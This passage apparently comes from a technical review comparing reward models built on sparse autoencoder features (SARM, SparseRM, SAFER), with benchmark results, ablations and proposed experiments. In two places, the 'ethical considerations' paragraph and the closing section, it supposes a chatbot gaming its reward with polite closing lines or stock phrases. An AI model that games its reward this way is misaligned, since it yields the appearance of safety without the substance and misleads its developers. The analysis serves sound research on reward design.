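SARM is therefore not an embedding classifier in the usual sense. Training can change which texts activate a feature, so descriptions written beforehand may no longer fit. Zhang and colleagues sensibly have GPT-4o describe the features after training. Even then, training might have changed the lower layers so that a feature carries information its description doesn't mention.

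Some descriptions look reasonable. A feature for harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, so it lowers the reward. But a feature that GPT-4o described as "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and its example texts include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If this feature responds to polite closing lines, a chatbot could raise its reward by adding such a line to every answer.

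The largest version of SARM, which keeps about 4 billion parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An older Skywork model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. The benchmark's margin of error is about two points, so this version is about as accurate as those two models. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2 scored much higher, at 84.1. SARM versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2.

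Replacing the trained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. Training the SAE on every token instead of final tokens gave 71.5. The trained encoder clearly helped, but measuring how much the readable features reduce accuracy would require training an ordinary linear reward model on the same middle layer.

A developer can change a preference in SARM by changing one feature's weight, which has no effect on the reward for any response that doesn't activate that feature. To test this, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the correct responses to RewardBench 2's safety questions, while the distribution of rewards for all other responses barely changed.

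The second group in this test combines wrong responses to safety questions with all responses from the other domains. Wrong safety responses make up only about a fifth of the group, so a change in their rewards could be hard to see. But the comparison that matters is between right and wrong responses to the same question. Suppose the feature's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the right response activates the feature at 2 and the wrong one at 0.5, the right response's reward lead grows by 0.45. If both activate it at 2, both rewards rise by 0.6 and the lead doesn't change.

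In their 2025 preprint, Zhang, Shi and colleagues chose the feature using the same RewardBench 2 safety questions they later tested on. For the published version, they chose it using a different benchmark, which makes that result more convincing. The preprint also acknowledges that SAE training is not guaranteed to produce the concepts a developer wants. For example, if several features represent refusals, changing one weight will change only part of the preference.

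### Selecting directions for a small reward model

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model fixed and trains only a small network on top. It uses features from existing public SAEs. For each feature, it compares the share of chosen responses that activate it with the share of rejected responses that do. It keeps the 128 features most skewed towards chosen responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones.

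The reward model's inputs are not the activations of these features but the embedding's dot products with their 256 vectors. A network with about 130,000 parameters turns these into a reward. Its training loss for a pair is

max(0, γ − (r_chosen − r_rejected))

so a pair stops affecting training once the chosen response leads by at least γ.

The dot products kept more information than the activations, but they are harder to interpret. In the earlier example with three concepts, a text with the medicine concept at strength 2 has an activation of 0 for violence but a dot product of −1 with the violence vector. The small network also mixes all 256 inputs, so no single weight shows how much a feature matters.

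Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM on about 1,000 preference pairs for each of three datasets. The table shows SparseRM's ranking accuracy when using Gemma-2-9B, alongside that of the same kind of network given other inputs.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseRM's selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
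| Whole embedding | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within three points of the selected ones on every dataset, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on what the features mean. The whole embedding did as well or slightly better. It contains all the information in SparseRM's inputs, so selecting directions can help only by stopping the network from using the rest of the embedding.

Feature selection may also pick up shortcuts. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on high- and low-reward reasoning attempts. Its features separated the two groups, but mostly by the form of the completion. SAFER has GPT-4o discard features that seem unrelated to safety, whereas SparseRM selects features by frequency alone. A developer could add a check like SAFER's before training the network.

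Liu and colleagues also used SparseRM to help train a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a preferred and a rejected response to each question, and SparseRM discarded the pair if it scored the rejected one higher. They then trained the chatbot on the remaining pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

For Gemma-2-9B, filtering with SparseRM raised accuracy on SafeRLHF from 78.1% to 79.9%, and filtering with the whole-embedding reward model raised it to 78.7%. The two filters differ by only 12 of 1,000 test pairs, which is within the margin of error of about two points if the resulting chatbots disagree on a tenth of the pairs. SparseRM improved the smaller Gemma-2-2B more, from 73.4% to 79.5%, but filtering with a conventional reward model that has many more trained parameters achieved 79.4%. These scores measure whether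 the chatbot gives a higher probability to the safer of two existing responses, not whether it writes safer ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that SparseRM works better on responses unlike its training data. They found that the chatbot's responses were more similar to the training responses in SparseRM's inputs than in the whole embedding. But if many of the 256 vectors point in similar directions, they could make any two texts look alike, so the similarity is weak evidence that SparseRM scores such responses better. Filtering with random directions would be a useful comparison.

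### What a developer can inspect and change

| Method | What a developer can inspect | What a developer can change | Evidence from training a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 32 safety features and a score for each preference pair | Which pairs and labels the reward model learns from | None |
| SARM | Each active feature's exact contribution to a reward | The weight of any feature | None |
| SparseRM | The list of 256 selected directions | Which directions the network receives | Small improvements from filtering, with no test of changing a direction |

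SARM gives the most direct control, but inspecting a reward still takes work because up to 192 features can contribute to the reward for a single response in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. SAFER is easier to add to an existing project because the final reward model can have any design. SparseRM needs the fewest resources to train, but offers the least insight into individual decisions. Developers could also consider *SteerRM* (2026), which uses SAE features to correct an existing reward model. *SteerRM* points out that SARM and SparseRM both need retraining or a changed design.

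None of the three studies changed a feature's weight and then trained a chatbot on the new reward. SARM's experiment shows only that the rewards changed. The chatbot might not change if its responses to a given prompt all activate the feature equally. It might also learn to trigger the feature with a stock phrase instead of behaving more safely. *SAEPO* (2026) does use an SAE while training a language model, but for the different purpose of assigning credit to tokens.

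To test SARM's control properly, a developer could train several copies of the same chatbot on the original reward and several on a reward with a changed safety weight. People would then judge the copies' responses to harmful requests and to harmless requests that sound alarming. The comparison should also track the responses' length, confidence and accuracy, since Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one bias can strengthen another.
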